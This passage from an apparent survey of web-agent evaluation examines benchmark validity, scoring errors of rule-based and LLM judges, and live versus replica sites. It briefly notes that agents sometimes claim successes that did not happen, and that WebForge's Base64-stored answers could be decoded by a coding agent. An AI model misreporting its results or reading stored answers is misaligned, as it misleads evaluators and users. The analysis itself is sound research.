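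Generated sites often have faults that make tasks impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 sites for *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* and found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. The rest failed because of faults such as broken links or contradictory records. An agent rewarded only for success learns nothing useful from an impossible task, so about half the practice would have been wasted. The team's program checks each site's pages, links and database against one another and repairs the faults, which raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. Agents trained on the repaired sites also transferred better to other benchmarks.

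*WebWorld* replaces working sites with a model that simulates how pages respond. *WebWorld* reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 8,000 successful simulated runs produced gains of 9.9% on MiniWoB++ and 10.9% on WebArena. Within WebArena, the gain was 18.3% on the forum and 12.0% on GitLab.

Most of these projects measure transfer on other benchmarks, but *Fara-1.5* (2026) includes a direct test on live sites. It builds replicas of four sites from the WebVoyager benchmark (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub), fine-tunes a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on runs collected on the replicas, and tests the model on the four originals. The model did better on the originals than a control model fine-tuned on a small amount of data from other sites.

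| Source | Where the agent trained | Where it was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | tasks on 127,645 real sites | 1,167 unseen live sites | from 26.2% to 42.9% |
| *Fara-1.5* | replicas of four sites | the same four sites, live | better than the control |
| *WebWorld* | simulated web | MiniWoB++ and WebArena | gains of 9.9% and 10.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 500 generated sites, checked and repaired | WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++ | improved transfer |
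| Kar and colleagues | thousands of recorded and generated environments | several web navigation benchmarks | ahead of open models of similar size |

The sizes of these gains are not comparable because the base models, tests and judges all differ. The first two rows also support different claims. *WebGym* tested its agent on sites it had never seen, while *Fara-1.5* tested its agent on four sites after training it on copies of them. The second setup is closer to that of a company that wants an agent for its own back office and can build a copy for training. The trained model in *Fara-1.5* also had more data than the control, so some of its advantage may come from extra practice of any kind. Giving the control an equal number of runs on replicas of unrelated sites would test this.

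Transfer is also hard to test on the tasks that make generated sites most attractive. *Fara-1.5* recommends these sites for tasks that developers cannot collect on the open web. Purchases and account changes are examples, but testing them live would involve real payments and real changes. Evidence of transfer is therefore easiest to get for looking up information, where an agent could have trained on the live site anyway.

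These recent studies use MiniWoB++ to test agents trained elsewhere. None of them trains an agent on MiniWoB++ alone and then measures its improvement on live websites, so direct evidence that training on MiniWoB++ helps on real sites is still missing.

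## Checking results on live websites and how success was judged

OpenAI's web agent Operator completes 87%, 68.6% or 61.3% of tasks on live websites, depending on who ran the test. Testing on live websites removes the difference between test pages and production pages. But someone still has to choose the tasks and sites, and a person or program has to decide whether the agent succeeded.

### WebVoyager and its scores near 90%

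The 87% comes from WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. By early 2025 several developers were reporting success rates between 80% and 90% on it. Akkil and colleagues had two people check every task. They also compared how earlier evaluations had used the tasks, and found that the teams had not really run the same evaluation.

About 15% of the tasks hardly need a web agent. One asks for the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model may be able to give without browsing. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed, so teams had to pick new ones. A date several months ahead takes more clicks to reach in a calendar. The tasks do not require the agent to stay on the intended site, so an agent that gets stuck on a recipe site can look for the recipe elsewhere.

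Some teams dropped or edited tasks by their own criteria. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one for at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were just difficult, and reported 89% on the other 588. Counting the removed tasks as failures gives about 81%.

Akkil and colleagues revised WebVoyager to create Emergence WebVoyager. They named the required site in each task, set dates relative to the day of the test, replaced the easy tasks and wrote success criteria for human raters. Operator scored 68.6% on the new version, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original. Harder replacement tasks cannot explain the whole difference, because Operator would have dropped only to 72% even if it had completed all the easy tasks in the old set and failed every replacement.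 The rest probably comes from the stricter rules, the scoring and the unknown number of tasks that OpenAI left out of its test. The choice of sites is very unlikely to be responsible, because it changed little.

### 300 tasks on 136 websites

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested agents on a wider range of sites with Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They call a task easy if a person needed at most five steps, medium for six to ten, and hard for 11 or more. Each agent started on the task's own site with an instruction not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run.

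| Agent | All tasks | Easy (83) | Medium (143) | Hard (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 83.1% | about 58% | about 43% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% |

Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, gives the breakdown for five of the agents. Operator's figures for medium and hard tasks can be calculated from the average drops that Xue and colleagues report across all six agents.

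On easy tasks, Operator did almost as well as OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager, so harder tasks could account for most of its drop. Browser Use's drop cannot be explained this way, because it completed only 55% of the easy tasks here, compared with the 89% its developers had reported on WebVoyager. The ban on Google Search and the way its developers had scored their own runs are likely reasons.

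The agents also had different step limits. To control costs, Xue and colleagues stopped SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps and Claude 3.7 after 50. Operator ran in OpenAI's own browser and took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. At that rate, the shortest hard task takes about 29 steps, so a 25-step limit would stop any agent that explored sites as thoroughly as Operator before it finished a hard task.

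Xue and colleagues built an agent that writes a Google query, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there, to see how much of WebVoyager could be solved without really using the sites. It completed 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 sampled Online-Mind2Web tasks. The standard error of that 29-point difference is about 6.5 points, so chance does not explain it. The Online-Mind2Web sample had nearly equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, but weighting them to match the full benchmark raises the 22% only to about 23%.

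WebVoyager has a problem with construct validity. Its users cite the score as evidence that an agent can operate websites, but an agent can earn about half the points by searching the web. The tasks allow this shortcut even though the pages are real.

Operator's mistakes also show which skills the harder tasks need. In 57.7% of its errors, it applied the wrong filter or sort order, or none at all, and in another 19.6% it took a wrong path through the site. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the same weakness on ServiceNow's lists.

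### The tasks and sites that Online-Mind2Web leaves out

Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random from the 2023 Mind2Web collection and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They chose 167 of the remaining tasks to be as different from one another as possible. They also rewrote 24 others, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for busy websites. They excluded ambiguous requests and sites with strong bot protection, such as CAPTCHAs.

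The exclusions are reasonable, because nobody can complete a task that depends on a feature the site has removed, and raters cannot agree on whether an agent has met a vague request. But the exclusions also mean that Operator's 61.3% success rate applies only to clearly worded requests on popular sites that allow agents. People often word requests vaguely, and an agent that has to ask what they mean, or guess, might do worse.

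Excluding protected sites matters most where protection is common. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited the sites of 555 merchants with two automated clients that openly identified themselves. Neither client could read the home page at 18.9% of the sites. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

Operator's 61.3% success rate would fall to 49.7% if 18.9% of tasks were on sites that blocked the agent, and to 35% if that share were 43%, the figure for travel sites.

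These figures are only illustrations. The merchants were clients of two payment companies, not a random sample of the web, and an agent that runs in a person's own browser may get past barriers that stop a declared bot. But a site that lets an agent load its home page may still block it at the checkout.

Excluding blocked sites is reasonable if the claim is that an agent can operate a website once it is inside, but they should count as failures if the claim is that the agent will complete the tasks users delegate to it. Akkil and colleagues chose a middle course by letting a person solve CAPTCHAs for the agent and allowing retries after outages, so their 68.6% result applies to an agent with human help.

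### Rules, people and language models as judges

Judging success with scripted rules takes the fewest resources. A rule might check for a certain web address, an element on the final page or a particular answer. The results are consistent, but a rule can reject a success that its writer did not foresee. For example, if the task is to comment on an advertisement for a certain phone, the agent may find an advertisement other than the one the rule expects that fits the request equally well.

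*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often benchmarks' own rules misjudge whether a run succeeded. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. The experts judged 83.8% of the runs that the rules had passed to be successful (the rules' precision), but the rules had passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful (their recall). The rules therefore wrongly rejected far more runs than they wrongly passed.

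The undercount was not the same for every model. These are the results for WebArena, from fewer than 80 tasks per model:

| Model | Success according to experts | Success according to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The rules rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although it scores nine points lower in the experts' judgments. The rules also shrink Claude's lead over Llama from 33 points to 12. They may underrate better models more because those models find more solutions that the rules don't anticipate, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

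These errors affect the earlier comparison between toy and realistic benchmarks, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34 points lower on WebArena than on MiniWoB. Across the four models in the table, the experts counted about 1.5 times as many successes as the rules did. If that ratio also held for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its WebArena score would rise from 36% to about 53%, and the gap would shrink to about 17 points. This correction is rough because the ratio varies from 1.1 to 1.8 between models, but checker errors may account for a substantial part of the apparent loss on realistic sites.

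Human raters can recognise an unexpected solution, but they are slow and do not always agree. When a second expert labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs for Lù and colleagues, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time. Akkil and colleagues used written success criteria for each task and reached 95.9% agreement.

An LLM judge is a language model that decides from screenshots and the action log whether the agent completed the task. It costs less than a person and is more flexible than a rule. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges. The highest precision was 69.8%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. The judges' recall was between 71% and 90%, higher than that of the rules.

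WebVoyager came with an LLM judge of its own, which agreed with people on 74% to 79% of runs when Xue and colleagues tested it. It reads the agent's closing message, and agents sometimes describe a success that did not happen, as they did in WebPageBench. Long runs cause a further problem. A judge that receives every screenshot can run out of space for them, and one that sees only the last screenshot cannot tell what the agent did earlier. Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to avoid both problems. Suppose the task is to find a restaurant in a given district with at least four stars. The judge then works as follows:

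1. **Key points.** A language model lists the requirements stated in the task, here the district and the rating.
2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and rates from 1 to 5 how much it helps to show whether the agent met the requirements. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

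The evaluation excludes the agent's closing message. The benchmark's official site, OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, asks submitters to leave it out because it causes false positives.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, not far below the 89.3% agreement between two experts, though that figure comes from a different set of tasks. WebJudge is instructed to fail a run if the task asks for items between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0 to $200. It must also fail a run if the agent types all the requirements into a search box, even if the results meet them. A user who only wanted a suitable item might call either run a success.

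### How scoring errors change a measured gap

Suppose an agent's true success rate is *s*. The checker wrongly rejects a share β of its successes (false negatives) and wrongly passes a share α of its failures (false positives). The measured success rate *m* is then

*m* = (1 − β)*s* + α(1 − *s*)

In an invented example, agent A completes 90% of the tasks on a toy benchmark whose checker makes no mistakes. On live sites it completes 70%, and a weaker agent B completes 50%. The table shows what three checkers would report for the live runs.

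| Checker | Successes rejected (β) | Failures passed (α) | A's measured rate | B's measured rate | A's apparent drop from 90% | A's apparent lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Strict | 20% | 10% | 59% | 45% | 31 points | 14 points |
| Lenient | 5% | 40% | 78.5% | 67.5% | 11.5 points | 11 points |

The strict checker overstates the gap between toy and live sites by half, and the lenient one understates it by almost half. Both reduce agent A's measured lead over agent B, which equals the true lead multiplied by 1 − α − β. This reduction is predictable only if the checker has the same error rates for both agents.

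WebJudge did not. These are its verdicts on the same runs of the two best agents in the 2025 test:

| Agent | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| Operator's lead | 5.0 points | 11.0 points | 12.1 points |

Changing the model inside the judge moves Operator's score by 13.5 points, and with either model, the judge more than doubles Operator's lead over Claude compared with human evaluation. The agreement rates help explain why. False positives plus false negatives equal the share of runs on which the judge and people disagree, and false positives minus false negatives equal the error in the success rate. For Operator with the o4-mini judge, the sum is 16.3% of runs and the difference is −3.0 points, which gives 6.7% false positives and 9.7% false negatives. The same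 calculation for Claude gives 4.4% and 13.4%. The judge therefore rejected about 16% of Operator's successes and 24% of Claude's.

An agreement rate alone does not show whether a judge's errors raise or lower the measured success rate. *StructAgent* (2026) reports testing a similar judge on 150 runs labelled by people. The judge agreed with the labels on 129 runs, or 86%. It passed seven failures and rejected 14 successes, so the success rate it measured was only 4.7 points too low. If all 21 errors had been of the same kind, agreement would still have been 86%, but the success rate would have been off by 14 points.

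Correcting only one kind of judging error can make a success rate less accurate. The developers of Browser Use had people recheck the WebVoyager runs that their automatic judge had marked as failures or left undecided, but not those it had marked as successes. This favours a higher score, as Akkil and colleagues point out, because it removes false negatives and leaves every false positive in place.

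### Scores in late 2026

The best agents now do much better on Online-Mind2Web than those of 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 92.8% for a model that worked from screenshots alone. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models control the browser by writing terminal commands, and GPT-5.5 completed 89.4% of the tasks. It completed 92.9% of the easy tasks and 90.5% of the hard ones, so the steep drop earlier agents showed on harder tasks has almost disappeared.

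Small open models have also improved. A four-billion-parameter agent in *OpenWebRL* (2026) averages 68.4% across WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks. The project's agents beat GPT-5 and the earlier computer-use agents from OpenAI and Google on the last two benchmarks.

It is harder to say how well any one model does. *HyWe* (2026), which presents an agent that switches between searching and operating sites, reports a score of 74.7% for GPT-5.5, almost 15 points below the CUAWright result.

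| Model | Reported by | How the agent worked | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | screenshots | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Lu, Lee and colleagues | terminal commands | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Lu, Lee and colleagues, from an earlier study | screenshots | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Lu, Lee and colleagues | terminal commands | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | *HyWe* | listed as a baseline | 74.7% |

The spread probably reflects both harnesses and scoring. The 4.7-point gap between the last two GPT-5.4 rows is less than twice its standard error if we treat the runs as independent. On the longer Odysseys tasks, however, the same change of harness raised GPT-5.4 from 33.5% to 77.5%, far too large a rise to be chance. The judge also saw different evidence, because Lu, Lee and colleagues instructed the agent to save the important screenshots itself, whereas an ordinary harness records one at every step. It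 would be hard to tell if the agent had left out an unfavourable screenshot, although nothing suggests that it did.

Steel.dev lists an even higher score, 97.0% for a commercial version of Browser Use, which its developers measured with a judge of their own. The same page gives two scores for each of four agents, one from people and one from WebJudge:

| Agent | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
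| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Human evaluators scored Claude 4.0 six points higher than Claude 4.5, but WebJudge scored it almost 12 points lower. These figures come from the company that makes Navigator, so an independent check would be useful. Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard could provide one, but its maintainers have stopped adding new models while they work on measuring reliability.

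When agents score around 90%, the judge's errors are as large as the gap between that score and 100%. If WebJudge still rejected 16% of successes, as it did for Operator, a perfect agent would score 84%. Several agents now score higher than that, so their judges must reject a smaller share of successes. The agreement rates from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how accurately judges score today's agents.

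Even two live-site benchmarks can disagree about which model is better. *HyWe* lists five models with scores on both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web:

| Model | WebVoyager | Rank | Online-Mind2Web | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.6% | 1 | 57.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 2 | 74.7% | 1 |
| o3 | 79.3% | 3 | 55.4% | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.8% | 4 | 68.9% | 2 |
| Seed2.1-Pro | 70.6% | 5 | 59.2% | 3 |

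Spearman's rank correlation between the two columns is −0.10, so the two rankings show essentially no agreement. MiniWoB and WebArena reached 0.83 in the BrowserGym experiment, but that experiment used one harness for every model, while the figures here may come from different harnesses. The −0.10 is also very uncertain because it covers only five models. Still, it doesn't support the assumption that two tests on real websites must rank models alike.

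Most of the gap that Xue and colleagues found on Online-Mind2Web has closed. The best agents now score about as high there as developers claimed on WebVoyager in early 2025, even though its tasks are much harder to solve by searching. Some of the gain may come from developers tuning their agents to the tasks, which have been public since 2025. The scores also mainly reflect how well agents find things, because few of the tasks require them to change anything.

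### Tasks that need analysis or change something on the site

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks, which involve finding data, analysing it and sometimes writing a report or posting the result. It has 870 tasks on 29 websites, with a live version and a version that uses frozen copies of some of the sites. Browser Use with GPT-4o completed 13.2% of the tasks, while people completed about 90%. Hsu and colleagues cite a much higher score of 81.1% for Browser Use on WebVoyager.

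This 68-point drop reflects the change in tasks more than the use of real pages, because WebVoyager also runs on live websites. WebDS tasks require skills that WebVoyager does not test, such as combining figures from several sources or running a calculation on a downloaded file, so an agent can be good at using websites and still fail them. WebVoyager's problems with scoring and omitted tasks also affect the 81.1%, so the true drop may be smaller. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 13.2% on WebDS is a poor estimate for current models.

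Purchases and applications are difficult to test because a successful run has real consequences. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these consequences by blocking the final request that the browser sends, such as the one that places an order. (This is a different group from the one that repaired generated training sites.) A person first completed each of the 153 tasks, on 144 live sites, and identified that request. When an agent tries to send it, the test software records it and stops it from reaching the server. Everything before then happens on the real site, with its logins and bot defences. A language model compares the agent's run with the person's to decide whether the agent succeeded.

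The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. On 68 of the tasks, all eight models failed. GPT-5.4 scores between 83% and 93% on Online-Mind2Web, and its low score here is mostly because it stopped early in this harness. Its median run had only four browser actions, and it ended 85 of its 153 runs by itself. It might continue for longer in another harness.

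Sonnet's failures are more informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined 26 of them and sometimes found more than one cause:

| Cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Blocked by bot protection | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeated actions on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented details for a form | 2 |

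If this small sample is typical, the agent would score at most 54% even if it got past every bot defence. So blocked access, which Online-Mind2Web is designed to avoid, explains a good part of the low score but not most of it. The agent can also fail by stopping just before it places an order, which search tasks cannot test. In one run, it put a cleanser and a serum in the basket, went to the checkout and stopped halfway through typing the address.

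ClawBench's scoring has weaknesses too. Its judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that also came first. A human check found little sign of favouritism, since people passed 34.6% of Sonnet's runs, slightly more than the judge did. The check on GPT-5.4's 153 runs is more troubling. The judge passed ten and people passed 13, and they agreed on 85% of verdicts. The remaining 23 verdicts account for all ten of the judge's passes and all 13 of the human ones, so no run was passed by both. When successes are this rare, even a judge that failed every run would agree with people most of the time (91.5% here), so a high agreement rate is almost no evidence that the judge is accurate.

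A pass does not always mean that an order would have gone through. Across all eight models, the judge passed 215 runs, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111. The judge may pass a run that completed every earlier step and then got stuck at a permitted point, so at least 104 of the passes must have been either runs like this or mistakes.

The benchmark also leaves out payments that the software cannot safely intercept, paid subscriptions, and sites that require an identity check or a code sent by phone. These obstacles are common, so even this benchmark covers only some everyday transactions.

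On TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard for a newer version with 130 tasks, a model called Owl Alpha sent a final request of the right form in 63 tasks (48.5%). A language model then checked the contents of those requests and confirmed that they met the instruction in only 24 tasks (18.5%). Checking only the form would therefore have more than doubled the success rate, whereas the rules that Lù and colleagues studied reported too few successes.

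The published scores do not show that the gap has closed for transactions like these. But the original test of eight models did not include GPT-5.5 or the stronger models released since, and the improvement on Online-Mind2Web suggests that these newer models would do better, at least on sites that do not block them.

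## Designing an evaluation that supports a claim about real websites

A test on live websites includes whatever an agent would meet in use, but the sites change between runs and purchases are hard to undo. A test on copies avoids both problems but leaves out part of the real site. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap between tests and real use with better copies, generated websites, larger sets of live sites and tasks from ordinary users. These designs support different claims, so a good evaluation will usually need more than one.

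### Replica sites

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, contains imitations of 11 popular services, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and Uber, and 112 tasks to perform on them. Every price, message and date is fixed, so all agents see the same site. Each site stores its data in the browser. When the agent finishes, a program compares the data from before and after the run and checks for the required changes, such as a booking with the right dates. If the task is to answer a question, an LLM judge marks the answer against a rubric. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that does not exist, to test whether the agent reports that it can't complete them.

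A replica also lets an evaluator stage events that nobody could arrange on the original. One setting makes the ride-hailing site fail to find a driver, and others slow the site down or remove the labels that screen readers use. However, the agent starts logged in, the sites have no CAPTCHAs, and the data is synthetic.

The best model in the standard harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the tasks. People given three minutes per task completed 96.42%. Three of the agents that Garg and colleagues tested have counterparts in the live test by Xue and colleagues, which gives a rough check on whether REAL predicts live performance, though the model versions may differ.

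| Agent | REAL | Online-Mind2Web, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer-use agent | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| Browser Use | 30% to 35%, depending on the model | 30.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 7.1% | 61.3% |

The first two agents rank in the same order on the replicas and the live sites. OpenAI's agent came last on the replicas by a wide margin and first on the live sites. Easier access and cleaner pages seem unlikely to have made it so much worse, so the more likely cause is a poor fit between the agent and the harness. For example, an agent that stops to ask the user for confirmation fails every task in which nobody answers. Garg and colleagues state in a legal disclaimer that their results "should not be construed as equivalent to performing actions on actual websites", and that warning applies to at least this agent.

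*WebArena-Pro* covers more kinds of software, with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications for office work, communication, analytics, business operations, media and travel. Several, such as Nextcloud and Mattermost, are products that organisations use. The test software restores each application before every task. The original WebArena lets changes persist between tasks, so an agent's mistake in one task can spoil a later one. WebArena-Pro also has a separate template for every task, whereas WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates.

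Two of the applications, Nextcloud and MyDrive, both store files but have different page structures and permission systems. An evaluator can see whether an agent that manages files in one can also do it in the other. This is an easy way to test transfer between interfaces, and other benchmarks could copy it. The comparison does not extend to the real services the applications are modelled on, because the benchmark reproduces their workflow but not all their features or data.

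WebArena-Pro divides each task into requirements, all of which the agent must meet. Fixed rules check each requirement first. If a requirement fails, an LLM judge can still pass it, unless the expected result is unambiguous, such as an exact name. The judge should therefore accept many of the valid solutions that WebArena's own rules rejected. But it reviews only failures, so it won't catch a requirement that the rules passed by mistake.

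The *WebArena-Pro* abstract for ICML gives a best result of 37.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro within 50 steps. In the November 2026 version, the best result is 62.3%, shared by two coding agents: Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark's general-purpose agent reached only 30.3%, with models including a variant of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harness probably explains much of the gap between 30% and 62%, though the models differ too. Anyone who quotes a score from this benchmark therefore needs to name the version, the harness and the model.

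### Generated sites and the three-way conflict

*WebForge* argues that existing benchmarks trade off realism, reproducibility and scale. Live sites are realistic but their tasks expire, while hosted copies stay the same but lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays of the real web. Both kinds of benchmark need so much manual work that they remain small. *WebForge* claims to resolve this conflict by having AI agents build the whole benchmark.

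The first agent plans a task. The second builds a website for it, using photographs, product details and design ideas from real sites. The third repairs dead links and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. The fourth follows the planned solution in a browser, and the pipeline keeps the task only if the solution works. It kept 934 of the 1,260 generated tasks.

One task is to book a wedding venue in May 2026. The agent has to compare a coloured price calendar with a chart of when the white roses bloom, find the one Saturday that suits both, book for 80 guests, and report the confirmation code and the total of $11,440. A wrong booking also produces a code in the same format, so the agent cannot tell from the code that it made a mistake. The evaluator can use the code to identify which mistake the agent made.

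Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 75.9% overall and 58.0% on the hardest third of the design. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 59.5%.

The pipeline achieves scale and is mostly reproducible, since a site is just a folder of files that anyone can open. Runs are not exactly repeatable because the wedding site's pop-up appears after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds, so the same agent can encounter it at different points in two runs. Fixing the random seed would solve this.

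The claim is weakest on realism. The sites have no server behind them, and *WebForge* acknowledges that they cannot reproduce live prices, several people editing at once, or records that persist between sessions. It also acknowledges that a generated shop has at most hundreds of products, where a real one may have millions. On the wedding site, four of the five venues in the search results lead to a page that reads "Content Unavailable". The pipeline also replaced the browser's built-in alert windows with messages on the page, because many automation tools cannot dismiss alert windows. That makes the task solvable, but an agent with such a tool would still get stuck on a real site that uses alert windows.

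The final filter kept 88.9% of the information-finding tasks and 63.9% of the consumer transactions, so it removed a larger share of the transactions, which are also the hardest tasks to test live. Each task has its own site, which avoids the usual clustering by site. However, all 934 sites come from the same pipeline, so they may share design patterns.

Its protection against cheating is also weak. The site stores the answers in Base64, which *WebForge* calls encryption, but Base64 is an encoding with no key, so a coding agent that opens the data file could decode the answers with one command.

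*WebForge* compares its model ranking with one from an independent set of 100 hard tasks, as evidence that its scores carry over. The independent ranking is Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then GPT-5. WebForge's is the same, except that GPT-5.2 replaces GPT-5. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match one time in six. *WebForge* calls the rankings broadly consistent and leaves a formal correlation study to others.

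Realism, reproducibility and scale are hard to achieve together. Scale is mainly a question of cost, which automation reduces. Realism and reproducibility are harder to reconcile, because a real site changes, runs out of stock and responds to other people, so it cannot be the same for every test. WebForge is useful because it makes tests cheaper and less tidy, but those tests are still controlled.

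### Large sets of live sites

*WebRetriever* shows that live benchmarks can be large too, with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. It includes the 30 busiest sites in each of eight sectors, including healthcare, manufacturing and public services, and adds specialist sites from directories. At most 240 sites were chosen for their traffic, so more than two thirds of the collection are specialist sites. This makes it much broader than benchmarks of famous consumer sites, though it isn't a random sample of the web.

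The benchmark has three tests. In the first, the agent only has to reach the right page. In the second, it also receives a written guide to the operations involved. In the third, it has to find the page and extract the correct information.

| Agent, judged by people | Reach the page | Reach it with a guide | Reach it and extract the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, computer use | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21.0% |
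| Claude 4.5, computer use | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16.0% |
| Browser Use | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11.0% |

In the third test, Gemini reached the right page in 43% of tasks but also gave the right answer in only 21%. An evaluation that stops at the right page would report twice the success that a user gets. (This test has just 100 tasks, so its scores have standard errors of up to four points.)

Gemini and Claude agents of the same generation scored 69% and 55% on Online-Mind2Web when people judged them. On WebRetriever's first test, Gemini still ranked ahead of Claude, but both scored about half as much, even though agents only had to find the right page. The drop may be due to WebRetriever's wider range of sites, its different harness or its different task writers. "Success on live websites" is too broad a description of either benchmark's scores.

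*WebRetriever* gives its automatic judge the browser's network requests, along with the actions and the final screenshot. The requests show which filters the site received, which a screenshot may not show. The judge agreed with people on 91.2% of runs, but it reported success rates 1.3 to 4.9 points higher than people did for all six agents on both navigation tests. An evaluator could correct for this by having people mark a random sample of the runs.

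When a WebRetriever task expires, the benchmark's maintainers replace it with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from successive years are then based partly on different tasks.

### Tasks from real users

Researchers usually write benchmark instructions carefully, but users often do not. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) paid people to submit their own tasks. Two randomly chosen models attempted each task on the live web in the same harness, and the person who submitted it voted for the better attempt. After the researchers removed faulty sessions, 109 tasks from 98 people remained.

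Votes produce a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = exp(β*ᵢ*) / [exp(β*ᵢ*) + exp(β*ⱼ*)]

The method needs no answer key, so it works for vague requests, but it doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds. Comparing two agents that fail every task still produces a winner, and the study ignored votes that both were bad.

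DeepSeek R1 ranked first of the five models, although it was the only one that could not see screenshots. The result is fragile. With 109 votes, each model took part in about 44 comparisons, so its win rate has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. When new people judged 25 of the comparisons, their majority vote matched the original 63.2% of the time, and every disagreement involved a tie.

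Anupam and colleagues report a sizeable gap between human judges and language models after excluding ties for the humans. A fair comparison would exclude ties for the models too. The raw figures do not clearly show a gap, since GPT-4o matched the original votes 68% of the time, slightly more often than the new human majority did.

Tasks from real users also may not reflect real goals. These participants were paid to write tasks and were told to avoid anything that a search page or a chatbot could answer. Their tasks are more natural than most, but they do not show how often people want each kind done.

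*RealWebAssist*, by Ye, Shi and colleagues, comes closer to natural wording. Ten people each spent 40 minutes telling an experimenter aloud what to do on a computer. They said things like "go back and select the one to the right", changed their minds, and shortened their instructions once the experimenter knew the routine. GPT-4o drafted the list of goals, such as planning a trip to Japan, and the researchers edited it. The dataset contains 1,885 instructions in 107 tasks on 66 websites.

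The study scores models offline for safety and repeatability. A model sees the recorded screenshot and earlier instructions and must choose where to click. The best combination, o3 with a model specialised in locating page elements, got 76.7% of steps right but only 14.0% of whole tasks. A human operator completed 93.4%. Misunderstanding the instruction caused 56.7% of the combination's errors, and clicking the wrong place after understanding it caused the rest.

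The 14.0% probably understates how useful such an assistant would be, because a user can point out a wrong click, whereas the offline test ends the task there. The study is good evidence that benchmarks with tidy instructions miss a source of failure. Its ten participants came from one American campus and had an average age of 20, so it is weak evidence of how much failure that source causes for other users.

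### Separating a site's refusal from an agent's failure

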